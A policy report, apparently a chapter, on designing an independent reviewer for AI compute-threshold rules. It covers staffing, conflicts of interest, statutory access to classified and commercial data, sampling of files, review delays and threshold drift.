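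Shares need the strictest rule. Nobody in the office should hold shares, options or unvested stock in an AI developer, a cloud provider or a chip maker. Broad index funds are acceptable, since few pension savers could avoid owning a little Nvidia stock. Shares in a private AI company are harder to deal with because the owner often can't sell them. A blind trust, in which a manager trades without telling the owner, doesn't help if the owner knows the trust can't sell the shares. Someone who holds such shares should wait to join until they can sell them, or do only work that can't affect the company's value, though a small office may have no such work.

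**Cooling-off periods** keep people from moving straight between the office and those it studies. A new engineer might stay away from a former employer's files for two years. Departing staff who have read a company's confidential reports might have to wait a year before working for its competitors, and the same wait should apply to jobs with the regulator. The office should pay most of their salary for that year. Otherwise engineers would have to accept lower pay at the office and then a year without any, and few good candidates will agree to that.

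**Recusal**, or standing aside from a particular matter, works well for a single company's report but badly for questions about the rules themselves. An engineer who used to work for one of four reporting companies can leave that company's file to a colleague, but a recommendation to raise the threshold would affect all four. The engineer should disclose the connection and take part in such questions. Recusal also requires a second person who can do the job, so the training engineer and the advisers who fill in should not all come from the same company.

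The British panel shows how much a public register would need to contain. Its members join by invitation, and in 2025 half of them had backgrounds in defence or intelligence. IPCO's biography of one engineer mentions private customers, including privacy groups and cryptocurrency security companies, but doesn't name them. A compute adviser's customers might include a cloud provider, so the register should name them. It should also include links for which members aren't paid. In 2022 the panel visited a government agency that protects against eavesdropping and that IPCO can inspect. Calder later invited the agency to meet research teams at her university, and several collaborations followed. Such contacts can be proper, but readers of the panel's advice should still know about them.

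### An illustrative office

No government has set up an office like the one proposed below. The plan assumes a national regulator that receives a few dozen compute reports a year, and it keeps the single reviewer, deputy and independent advisers suggested earlier.

| Role | Time | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Full-time | Chooses the reviews and signs the reports |
| Deputy reviewer | Full-time | Runs the reviews and takes over if the post falls vacant |
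| Training engineer | Full-time | Recalculates totals and tests the counting rules |
| Data-centre engineer | Full-time | Checks chip, job and power records |
| Statistician | Full-time | Draws samples and looks for patterns across reports |
| Counsel | Full-time | Compares what officials do with what the law allows |
| Export-control analyst | Full-time | Examines licences, chip measures and customer ownership |
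| Records and security manager | Full-time | Controls access to files and keeps the register of interests |
| Three technical advisers | 30 days a year each | Review methods, cover recusals and publish separate opinions |

If the reviewer is a lawyer, the deputy should be a technologist, and vice versa. The eight full-time posts would cost $2 million a year, at an average of $250,000 each including pensions and office costs. The advisers would add $135,000 at $1,500 a day, and a reserve for contractors might be $300,000. The total of roughly $2.4 million is six times what the office would get from 1 per cent of a regulator's $40 million budget, so drafters who want this level of expertise should not rely on a percentage that small. A smaller office could hire the statistician and export analyst by the day. It should keep the training engineer on staff, because nobody else on the list could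 tell whether a contractor had checked a compute report properly.

### Signs that the expertise is failing

An office can lose its technical ability without anybody outside noticing, since its reports will still appear on time. Legislators and journalists could watch for these signs:

- The reports repeat the regulator's figures and never give a total that the office calculated itself.
- Every check uses the same utilisation rate, or the one the developer supplied.
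- Estimates appear without a range, even when they fall close to a threshold.
- The office has asked for summaries all year and never for a training log.
- The training engineer's post has been empty for more than six months.
- The advisers learned of an important finding when the office published it.
- Several years have passed without a technical disagreement between the office and the regulator.

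An office can also go wrong by changing its findings because of an assurance it hasn't checked. The BBC reported in June 2025 that British surveillance inspectors had rewritten a critical report after MI5 gave them false information about its handling of a violent agent. The inspectors told the BBC that MI5 had "misled" them. A compute reviewer could face a milder version of this when a regulator sees a draft and replies that a developer's total has already been verified. The reviewer's staff should ask for the calculation before changing the draft.

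Once a year, the advisers could also test the office by writing a fictional compute report with a deliberate error, such as treating a sparse model as dense, and putting it among the real files the office is due to check. If nobody finds the error, the reviewer should say so in the annual report.

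## Gaining access to classified and company data

A training engineer needs records to recalculate a compute report, and companies hold most of them. The law that creates the reviewer therefore has to specify which records the reviewer may read and on what terms.

### What cloud providers already record

Cloud providers keep a lot of information about their customers for ordinary business reasons, such as billing, finding faults and detecting fraud. Heim and colleagues sorted this information into five classes in 2024, using privacy policies and interviews with providers. In the table, a workload is any computing task, such as training a model, and a cluster is a group of linked machines that can work on a workload together.

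| Class of data | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster records | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the workload would probably run more slowly |
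| Machine records | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers did | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Workload contents | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Billing records are the most useful class of data for checking a compute report, because nobody can perform more operations than the rented chips allow. If a customer's chips could have performed at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, the customer can't have trained a 10^26 FLOP model on them in that year, whatever code it ran. But it could have split the run between two providers, so somebody has to add up both providers' records.

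Customer information is weaker evidence, because a provider's file can show that the provider asked for a company registration but not that the customer is who it claims to be. Heim and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on their riskier customers and those customers' ultimate owners. That would be reasonable for a few dozen companies renting enough chips to train a frontier model, but clearly excessive for 20,000 ordinary customers.

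Cluster and machine records can also help a provider tell what kind of workload a customer is running. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. They cite software that identified AI workloads in a research dataset with 95 per cent accuracy, but warn that the researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. If the software misclassified 5 per cent of each kind of workload, a provider with ten frontier training runs among 1,000 large workloads would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 others, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong.

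Two developments since 2024 affect these findings. Commerce's November 2026 rule gives chip suppliers a legal reason to ask where their customers come from, so the suppliers it covers should now have better identity records. Classifying workloads has probably become harder, because reinforcement learning makes a model generate many attempts, which resembles serving users more than one long pass over text. Software trained on the 2024 pattern could miss this kind of training, so a reviewer should ask when a provider last tested its software on it.

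The contents of a workload remain the hardest class of data to access. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, would eventually let a customer prove a fact about its code or data without revealing the rest. A drafter shouldn't make the reviewer's access depend on that technology, because most questions about how the rules work don't require anyone to read a customer's code.

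### Three holders and two barriers

The regulator, the developer and the cloud provider each hold part of the evidence. The regulator has companies' filings, its officials' notes and decisions, and the logs of who opened each file. The developer has the training logs and the working papers behind its reported total, while the cloud provider has the billing and identity records. A reviewer should normally begin with the regulator, because its files show how officials used the rules and reading them places no burden on companies. However, the only company information in those files is what the regulator thought to ask for.

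Government classification and commercial confidentiality are separate barriers to these records. Classification protects information whose release could harm national security, and commercial confidentiality protects information a competitor would like to have. Suppose Commerce suspects that a company in Singapore is renting chips for a Chinese parent. Commerce's file contains a classified intelligence report on the parent and invoices from the cloud provider, which are confidential but not classified.

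A reviewer with security clearance can read the intelligence report if the agency responsible for it accepts that the reviewer needs it. Clearance does not give the reviewer a right to see the invoices, and a statute may forbid officials to show company records to anyone outside a listed group. An engineer on loan from a university could have a legal right to read the invoices but no clearance for the report. The office needs both kinds of permission, and at least one technical member of staff should have both so that someone can compare the two documents.

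Clearance doesn't guarantee access to classified material either. Under the U.S. Code section *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, the GAO's access to intelligence information depends on a directive from the Director of National Intelligence. The directive must be consistent with the GAO's general right to agency records, but the Director who writes it also heads the agencies under review. A compute statute would do better to set the terms of access itself.

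### What the confidentiality laws allow

A reviewer can usually obtain commercially confidential information only through a statutory gateway, a legal provision that allows its disclosure to a named recipient. Three existing laws are relevant to compute rules, and they differ greatly in how they handle outside scrutiny.

#### The Defense Production Act

President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal authority for the quarterly compute reports that Commerce later proposed. The Act's information power, found in the U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Officials must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

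If a company asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose its information unless the president decides that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who deliberately breaks that rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The section has no express exception for Congress, the GAO or a reviewer. Lawmakers deleted an exception for Congress in 1992, but it covered only the records of a price-control office from the early 1950s, so the deletion looks like tidying rather than a decision to exclude Congress. Congress could still argue that a general ban on disclosure doesn't bind it, but a new reviewer could hardly rely on the same argument.

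The Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026, but a stopgap law signed that month extended defence production authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would renew the Act until 2031 and raise the maximum fine for breaching confidentiality to $100,000.

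#### The Export Control Reform Act

The remote-access rule is an export control, and export control law is much more favorable to congressional access. U.S. Code's *Enforcement* keeps licence applications, reports and investigation files from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. But it adds that "nothing in this section shall be construed as authorizing the withholding of information" from Congress or the GAO.

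The chair or senior minority member of a committee responsible for the subject can ask for the information, so the minority can seek access even when the majority isn't interested. The committee may not reveal what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. GAO staff may pass confidential or personally identifying information only to Congress. If a GAO unit used part-time technical advisers, the law would have to place them under the same restriction before they saw any files.

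A reviewer inside the executive branch would have weaker access than the GAO. Commerce may share licensing information with agencies that don't enforce export controls, but it decides case by case, so the reviewer would need its agreement each time. The GAO is therefore the better host on this point too, at least for rules that rest on export control law. If Commerce collected the same figures under the Defense Production Act, no provision of that Act would expressly give the GAO access to them.

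#### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The article provides for exchanges of information between authorities, but not for a standing reviewer.

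It is debatable whether a reviewer would be involved in the "application" of the Act, because the office would study how others apply it. Under a narrow reading, it would have no access, so a statute creating an EU reviewer should name the office in the article. The duty to delete data protects companies, but a reviewer who arrives 18 months later may find that officials have lawfully destroyed the files it needs. The law could require the Commission to keep a random sample of filings for the reviewer, and to record permanently what it received, what it did and when it deleted each file.

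#### Drafting a gateway for the reviewer

Legislatures have written exceptions of this kind before. The American statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, *22 USC 6744*, exempts companies' confidential information from public requests and lists exceptions. For example, a clause in compute rules could require the regulator to give the reviewer any record the reviewer considers relevant, despite any other duty of confidentiality. It could also bind the reviewer's staff and advisers to the same duties as the regulator's officials, and list who may receive information from them, such as a legislative committee or an inspector general.

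### Powers to compel evidence

A gateway permits disclosure but doesn't necessarily require it. Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010 lets the Monitor compel it. The Monitor can hold hearings, summon witnesses, and require people to produce documents or information, and failing to comply can be an offence. These powers apply to companies as well as officials.

Section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which provides for Britain's reviewer of terrorism law, includes no power to demand documents. Reviewers see secret papers by long custom instead. This works partly because the police and ministers hold most of the evidence. A compute reviewer with the same powers could ask a cloud provider how it checks its customers, but the provider could refuse to answer.

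In the United States, a power to compel companies would make it harder to protect the reviewer from dismissal by the president. Congress has, however, partly given such a power to its own auditor, the GAO. *Comptroller General, powers and duties*, an energy law provision in the U.S. Code, provides for access to energy companies' records and for subpoenas tied to a committee resolution, and limits the disclosure of trade secrets. Requiring a committee vote before each subpoena would be a sensible check on a GAO compute unit, but it would also let a committee friendly to a company protect it.

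The regulator could also collect company records at the reviewer's request, but existing law may not allow this. The export control statute grants the power to demand records "in order to enforce" the controls, and the Defense Production Act grants it for enforcing or administering that Act. A company could object that evaluating a rule is neither enforcing nor administering it. No court seems to have considered this question in this setting, so a compute statute should state that the regulator may use its powers to answer a reviewer's request.

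### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has tried giving government-cleared specialists deep access to a company's technology. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei supplied equipment for British networks, and the government wanted to manage the security risks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, and its staff examined Huawei's products, including their source code.

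Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) through a subsidiary and paid for it. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that the staff were nevertheless independent of the company. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), all 39 staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance required for members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months. In 2020, despite the pandemic, the staff produced 30 reports, most on single products.

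The Oversight Board, which the government added in 2014, monitored the centre's independence and competence and reported to the National Security Adviser every year. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence annually. The Board published its findings and decided that its report on 2020 didn't need a confidential annex.

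Huawei's money and its seat on the HCSEC Oversight Board did not prevent criticism. The Board accepted in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the Board could offer "only limited assurance" of this. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Board's fifth report described further significant problems in Huawei's engineering but did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state.

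Even with cleared staff and source code, the centre had trouble confirming that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Source code has to be converted into a version that machines can run, and if the version inspectors build differs from the one the company ships, they can't be sure they have examined the right code. Capacity Media reported that builds of the four products the centre had studied in depth were not reproducible at first, and that the centre and Huawei's developers had since fixed this for one of them. In the report on 2020, the Board saw progress on the problem but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security that year.

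A developer can give the reviewer a training log that matches its compute report but comes from a different run or covers only part of the right one. The reviewer should therefore check the log's dates, chip numbers and job records against documents the developer didn't write, such as the cloud provider's invoices.

The centre's ownership also caused problems. The auditors noted a delay in issuing the letter of authority that allowed it to operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed, and the Board objected that no contract should constrain that choice. Working on company premises may keep secrets safer, but the company should not employ the people who do the work, control their authority or choose what they see. It can correct factual errors in a draft, but its executives should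 not sit on the body that agrees and signs the findings, as Huawei's did.

The centre's job was narrower than a standing reviewer's, since it evaluated products and not the law. Huawei also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. A cloud provider has no comparable reason to open its files to an office that can't approve its products.

### Five tiers of access

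Even a reviewer with the right to see all the data will do most of its work with very little confidential material. The tiers below are one example of how to arrange access. Each tier exposes more than the one before, so the reviewer should move to the next only when it has a question it can't answer with the earlier tiers.

| Tier | What the reviewer sees | Question that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
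| Aggregate statistics | Numbers of reports, identity checks, refusals and transfers to other agencies | How many companies and customers do the rules reach? |
| Redacted filings | Compute reports and customer forms without names or sensitive details | Does everyone count the same things, and does the regulator ask for more than it uses? |
| Full filings, read on site | Complete reports, customer files and officials' notes | Is a reported total right, and did officials have a lawful reason for what they did? |
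| Interviews | Officials, engineers and compliance staff | Why did people act as they did, and what did nobody write down? |
| Raw logs | Training, chip and power records | Does a filing match what the chips actually did? |

Suppose a year's statistics record 20,000 identity checks and no rejected customers. This could mean that every customer was legitimate or that the checks were useless. The reviewer asks for 50 redacted forms and finds that a third have "not applicable" in the box for the company's owner. The reviewer then reads the full files on site and finds that several of these companies do have foreign parent companies. In an interview, the provider's compliance manager explains that its software accepts any text in the box. The reviewer has now learned how the rule works in practice without needing to open a training log.

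Aggregate statistics can reveal an individual company's figures when few companies report. If two developers have filed reports and the regulator publishes a combined total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the one that used 3 × 10^26 can work out that its rival used 2 × 10^26. The reviewer can see the total, but published tables should give a range or be delayed until more companies have reported.

On-site reading has a precedent in American law. A U.S. Code provision on data from federal statistical agencies requires the GAO to keep individually identifiable information at the agency where its staff review it. The compute reviewer's staff would similarly read full filings at the regulator, on a computer that can't copy or send files. They could take away calculations and notes without company names. They would need their own software on that computer so they could check the developer's calculations by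 running their own.

The EU AI Act has a useful test for the highest tier. Under Article 74, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, authorities may see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and if testing and documents have not been enough to tell. A compute reviewer could apply the same test to raw logs by recording what it wanted to know and why the filing, the invoices and an interview weren't enough.

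If access is granted strictly in steps, however, a reviewer who receives false statistics from the regulator may never see a reason to seek more. The law should let the reviewer read a random sample of full filings every year, and check at least one against raw logs, without having to suspect anything. The reviewer should also have the regulator's own access logs from the start, because they contain no training secrets and are the best evidence of misuse.

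### Logging, leaks and refusals

The reviewer's staff will also read sensitive files, so the office must keep its own access log. Each entry should give the reader's name, the file, the time and the reason. The regulator should not be able to see entries as they are made, because it would learn which official or decision the reviewer was investigating. If the files are on the regulator's system, an outside body such as a court office could hold the log and release it after a suspected leak. An inspector could check a sample of entries each year.

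The statute needs to address deliberate and careless leaks separately. The Defense Production Act punishes only deliberate breaches. Its possible prison term is a serious deterrent, but its $10,000 fine is tiny compared with the value of the information a frontier developer files. A larger fine would do little for a company whose secrets leaked because someone lost a notebook. The statute should make the government pay compensation for careless leaks, since an engineer on the reviewer's staff could never afford to. It should also protect staff who report wrongdoing to the legislative committee or inspector general it names.

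The GAO's general access law, section 716 of title 31, is a starting point for resolving refusals. If an agency refuses to hand over a record, the Comptroller General can request it formally in writing. The agency then has 20 days to answer, and the Comptroller General can eventually sue. But the president or the White House budget director can block a suit over some kinds of record, and the GAO can't sue over files on activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. That exclusion could cover classified files on foreign chip buyers.

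A compute statute could set a faster procedure. The regulator would have ten working days to produce a record or refuse in writing, and its head would have to sign any refusal personally. A judge with security clearance would then read the record and rule within a month. For classified records, the judge might let the reviewer see the substance while the agency withheld a source's name. The reviewer should publish the number of refusals and their general grounds, even when it can't describe the records.

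Agencies also try to limit what a reviewer may repeat. Another U.S. Code provision, on the GAO's use of statistical data, requires the GAO to send a draft report to the agency that supplied the information. The agency has ten working days to comment. It checks that the draft protects confidential information, but may also review it "for any other purpose". A compute statute should limit this review to secrecy and factual errors, and should treat failure to comment within that period as consent.

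### What companies object to

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, as companies will argue, and a small office would be an attractive target for hackers if it kept copies of every compute report. Heim and colleagues judge that even a careful customer of a security-conscious cloud provider is almost certainly not safe from state-backed hacking groups, and a reviewer with eight staff won't do better. The files should therefore stay where they are, and few people should be allowed to read them. The law can also exclude model weights, the values of a model's parameters, from every tier. Weights are among the most valuable things a thief could take, and checking a compute total requires only the number of parameters.

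Cloud providers object instead that they promised their customers privacy. Heim and colleagues found that providers already share customer records with other companies to prevent fraud and to market services, and with governments when the law requires it, so sharing records with a reviewer would not be a new kind of disclosure. But a customer who accepts a fraud check hasn't agreed to let a public office read its training logs, which is a good reason to keep most reviews to billing and identity records. A domestic statute can override a provider's contracts at home, though it may not override foreign privacy law for data held abroad.

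Some companies will worry about losing trade secret protection, which generally depends on taking reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The statute can address this in one sentence by providing that disclosure to the reviewer doesn't affect the information's trade secret status. It should give the same assurance for documents covered by legal privilege, or exclude them from disclosure.

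Companies can fairly object to the burden of these requests, because the regulator, the auditor and the reviewer may all ask for the same chip-hour records. The reviewer should have to check the regulator's files before asking a company, and accept records in the form the company already keeps. It could also publish the hours that companies spent answering its requests, since it measures the burden of everyone else's.

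### Drawing conclusions from 60 files

Companies can also reasonably object to handing over thousands of customer files, and the reviewer usually doesn't need that many. Suppose a cloud provider has 20,000 files, and the reviewer wants to know how often the provider failed to establish who controls a customer. The reviewer's statistician gets a complete numbered list of the files, picks 60 at random, and defines what counts as an error before anyone opens them.

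If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that all 60 files are correct is

(1 − *p*)^60

If 2 per cent of files contain errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 is about 30 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance falls to just under 5 per cent. A reviewer who finds no errors can therefore report with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of files gives the same answer quickly (3/60, or 5 per cent). In a population of 20,000 files, nearly 1,000 could still contain errors, so the reviewer must not write that the provider makes no mistakes. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 files without an error.

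If three of the 60 files contain errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 per cent, or 1,000 files, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 14 per cent, or about 200 to 2,800 files. Even this wide range may support a useful finding. If the regulator has told the legislature that only one file in 200 is wrong, the reviewer can report that the sample is hard to reconcile with that claim. It can't tell the legislature whether the real rate is 3 per cent or 10 without reading more files. The 60 files are only 0.3 per cent of the total, and the other 19,940 customers have kept their privacy.

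These figures hold only if the reviewer chooses the files. If the provider chooses them, 60 correct files are not reliable evidence about the rest. Refusals can also make the figures unreliable. Suppose the provider withholds six of the 60 files, citing foreign privacy law, and the other 54 are correct. Alongside the result for the 54, the reviewer should publish one that counts the six as errors, which gives an error rate of 10 per cent and an interval of roughly 4 to 21 per cent. A provider that knows this in advance has a reason to look harder for a lawful way to produce the files.

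A sample supports firmer claims about the whole than about smaller groups within it. If the 60 files include 20 from each of three providers, finding no errors at one provider is compatible with an error rate there of up to about 14 per cent. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare abuses. If officials had improperly passed five of the 20,000 files to the tax authority, a sample of 60 would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. To find those five, the reviewer would need to search the regulator's access and transfer logs for every file sent outside the regulator.

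## Timing reviews when the technology changes quickly

A sample of 60 files shows how a rule was working when the statistician drew the sample. Before the findings can lead to any change, the reviewer must write a report, officials must check it for secrets, and the government must decide how to respond. Security-law reviewers have been through these steps many times, and the dates of their reports suggest how old a compute reviewer's findings would be by the time anyone acted on them.

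### How long existing reviews take

Home Secretaries tell Parliament when they publish a report by the terrorism law reviewer and when they respond to it. The dates for the last five annual reports come from Braverman (2023, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*), Cleverly (2024, *Operation of the Terrorism Acts in 2021*), Cooper (2024), Mahmood (2025, *Terrorism Legislation*) and Mahmood (2026). The same reviewer wrote a first report on the laws against state threats, which the government published with its response (*Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, 2025).

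Australia's Monitor (INSLM) reviews one subject at a time, so its reviews have no year-end to count from. For the review of secrecy offences, the nearest equivalent is the last public hearing, which INSLM dates to 26 March 2024. The Law Council of Australia's *Response to secrecy offences review welcomed* (2024) gives the later dates for that review. The other Australian dates come from the Law Council's *INSLM’s review of powers to identify and disrupt cyber-enabled crime* (2025) and from INSLM's *Government Response to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor’s Review* (2026) and *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026).

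| Report | Period reviewed ends | Published | Government response | Months from end of period to publication | Months from end of period to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Terrorism Acts in 2020 | 31 December 2020 | 28 April 2022 | 31 January 2023 | 16 | 25 |
| UK, Terrorism Acts in 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 7 March 2023 | 27 February 2024 | 14 | 26 |
| UK, Terrorism Acts in 2022 | 31 December 2022 | 28 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 23 | 23 |
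| UK, Terrorism Acts in 2023 | 31 December 2023 | 15 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 18 | 23 |
| UK, Terrorism Acts in 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 29 April 2026 | Promised; apparently none by December 2026 | 16 | At least 23 |
| UK, state threats law in 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 16 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 12 | 12 |
| Australia, secrecy offences | Hearings ended 26 March 2024 | 27 June 2024 | 27 November 2024 | 3 | 8 |
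| Australia, data disruption powers | No fixed period | 1 September 2025 | 10 February 2026 | – | – |
| Australia, espionage offences | No fixed period | 23 July 2026 | Apparently pending | – | – |

In the four cases where the British government responded to a terrorism report, it did so about two years after the end of the year reviewed, and longer still after anything that happened earlier in that year. If police had begun to misuse a power in July 2021, the government would have answered the reviewer's finding 32 months after the misuse began.

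Much of the British delay comes after the reviewer has finished. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) says he gives the Home Secretary a draft each November, so that officials can check it for facts and security, and expects publication early the next year. If he kept to that practice, the Home Office held his report on 2022 for a year and his report on 2023 for eight months. Hall regrets both delays. Statute requires the Home Secretary to publish "as soon as" she is satisfied that publication won't prejudice a criminal trial, but sets no deadline in days. Hall's predecessor, in *Final update 2017* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2017), accepts that officials need time to check for sensitive material but regrets that they hadn't published his first report by Christmas.

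The Monitor delivered his latest report, apparently on the definition of terrorism, on 20 October 2026, and Australian law required the Attorney-General to table it within 30 days, according to INSLM. Ministers usually take most of that time. The Australian government took about five months to respond to each of the reports on secrecy and data disruption, although it could have answered the second one sooner. That response, Australian Government (2025), is dated November, three months before the government tabled it. The current Monitor is the first to work full-time, while Hall is a practising barrister with two reviewing posts.

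Vacancies can also delay the work. Hall's predecessor as terror watchdog left in October 2018, and *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy* (Lander, 2019) reports criticism that the post was empty when the Home Secretary took away Shamima Begum's citizenship. In 2026 the government avoided a long gap by naming Rupert Jones, a former judge, to replace Hall, whose term ended in November, according to LBC's *New terror laws watchdog vows to pay attention to ‘liberty and security’*.

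Two years is a tolerable delay for many findings about terrorism law. The power to stop travellers at ports has been in the same Act since 2000, so a criticism of how police used it in 2023 may still be useful in 2025. Even in this field, Hall warns that "slow law lags behind fast tech". A finding that a compute threshold catches the right companies, by contrast, could be out of date before the government reads it.

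### Threshold drift

Threshold drift is the change in what a fixed compute threshold catches as training runs grow and methods become more efficient. Larger runs bring more models above the threshold, while more efficient methods allow increasingly capable models to stay below it.

As training compute grows, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models of that scale. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the EU uses, would have gone from covering one model to covering more than 30 in 27 months.

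Better methods have the opposite effect, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of the saving range from about threefold to sixfold a year. At those rates, a capability that needed a reportable training run when the law took effect will soon need a much smaller one. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, written for a Californian working group on AI policy, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) list two other ways for a capable model to stay below a threshold. A developer can distil it from a larger model, or can give it more compute each time somebody uses it, which doesn't count as training. They warn that a single threshold may cover models that pose little risk and miss others that deserve attention.

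#### A worked example

Suppose a law takes effect with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the largest training run that day uses exactly 10^26. If the largest run then grows fivefold a year, after *t* years it is

5^*t*

times the threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* each year, the compute needed to match the day-one model falls to

10^26 ÷ *e*^*t* FLOP

| Time since the law took effect | Largest run as a multiple of the threshold | Compute to match the day-one model, threefold gains | Compute to match the day-one model, sixfold gains |
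|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 6.9 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 32 months | 73 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^23 |

If a reviewer can publish within four months of a change, the industry will still be roughly the same as when the change took effect. A British government usually takes two years to respond, and the wait for the misused power in the July 2021 example was 32 months. After 32 months, a developer could match the day-one model with about a twentieth of the reportable compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, or less than a hundredth if it improves sixfold.

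Companies far behind the leader will also cross the threshold if their runs grow at the same rate. A company whose largest run was a tenth of the threshold on day one will cross it after about 17 months, and one at a hundredth after about 34. Revenue tests like California's soften the effect, because a small developer that crosses the threshold avoids the heavier duties.

#### What the example depends on

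The growth rate matters most for the projected size of the largest run. At threefold annual growth, that run would be nine times the threshold after two years instead of 25 times. Epoch's estimate describes past growth, and a shortage of power, chips or money could slow future growth. A company can also make progress without a larger run. Epoch found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it released earlier the same year. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

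Outsiders can't easily tell whether fivefold growth continued in 2026, because the closed models released that year lack public estimates. A regulator that receives compute totals in its filings might know, and a reviewer with access to those filings would be one of the few people able to correct the public figures.

The multiples in the table also depend on the size of the largest run when the law took effect. If that run was already five times the threshold, every multiple is five times higher, as though the law had started a year late.

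For small models, the result depends on the efficiency estimate. After two years, threefold and sixfold annual gains give answers that differ by a factor of four. The example also assumes that everyone has access to the best methods. A developer who discovers how to train with less compute may keep the method secret for a year, and competitors would then need more compute than the table shows.

Whether the day-one model in the example is still worth reporting two years later depends on what the legislature was worried about. If it wanted early notice of the most advanced models, which nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise with the largest run. If it was worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because the ability is no less dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. No single threshold could serve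 both purposes well, because after two years at threefold gains, one low enough to catch a repeat of the day-one model would be less than a two-hundredth of the largest run.

A reviewer therefore can't judge whether a threshold has drifted without knowing its purpose. Weil and colleagues suggest writing that purpose into the law. One of their sample clauses would require future updates to the threshold to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The reviewer could then report on each purpose separately, and might recommend a rising compute threshold for identifying the most advanced models and capability tests for identifying those that increase risk.

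### Who can change a threshold now

Sastry and colleagues include regular review of compute rules among their safeguards because they expect progress in algorithms and hardware to weaken those rules. California, the EU and the FRONTIER Act each provide for such reviews, but none of them gives the job to an independent body.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. This is an improvement on SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Weil and colleagues note that its final draft had no way to update its scope except for inflation. The department doesn't receive the incident reports under SB 53, so it has no stake in keeping them coming. But it is part of the state's executive branch and answers to the governor. It also can't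 change the threshold itself, so a good recommendation may have to wait while the legislature deals with other business.

**European Union.** The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. It can raise or lower the threshold, which makes this the most flexible of the three arrangements. The Commission also enforces the duty that the threshold triggers, and no outside body would be required to ask why if it left the threshold unchanged for five years.

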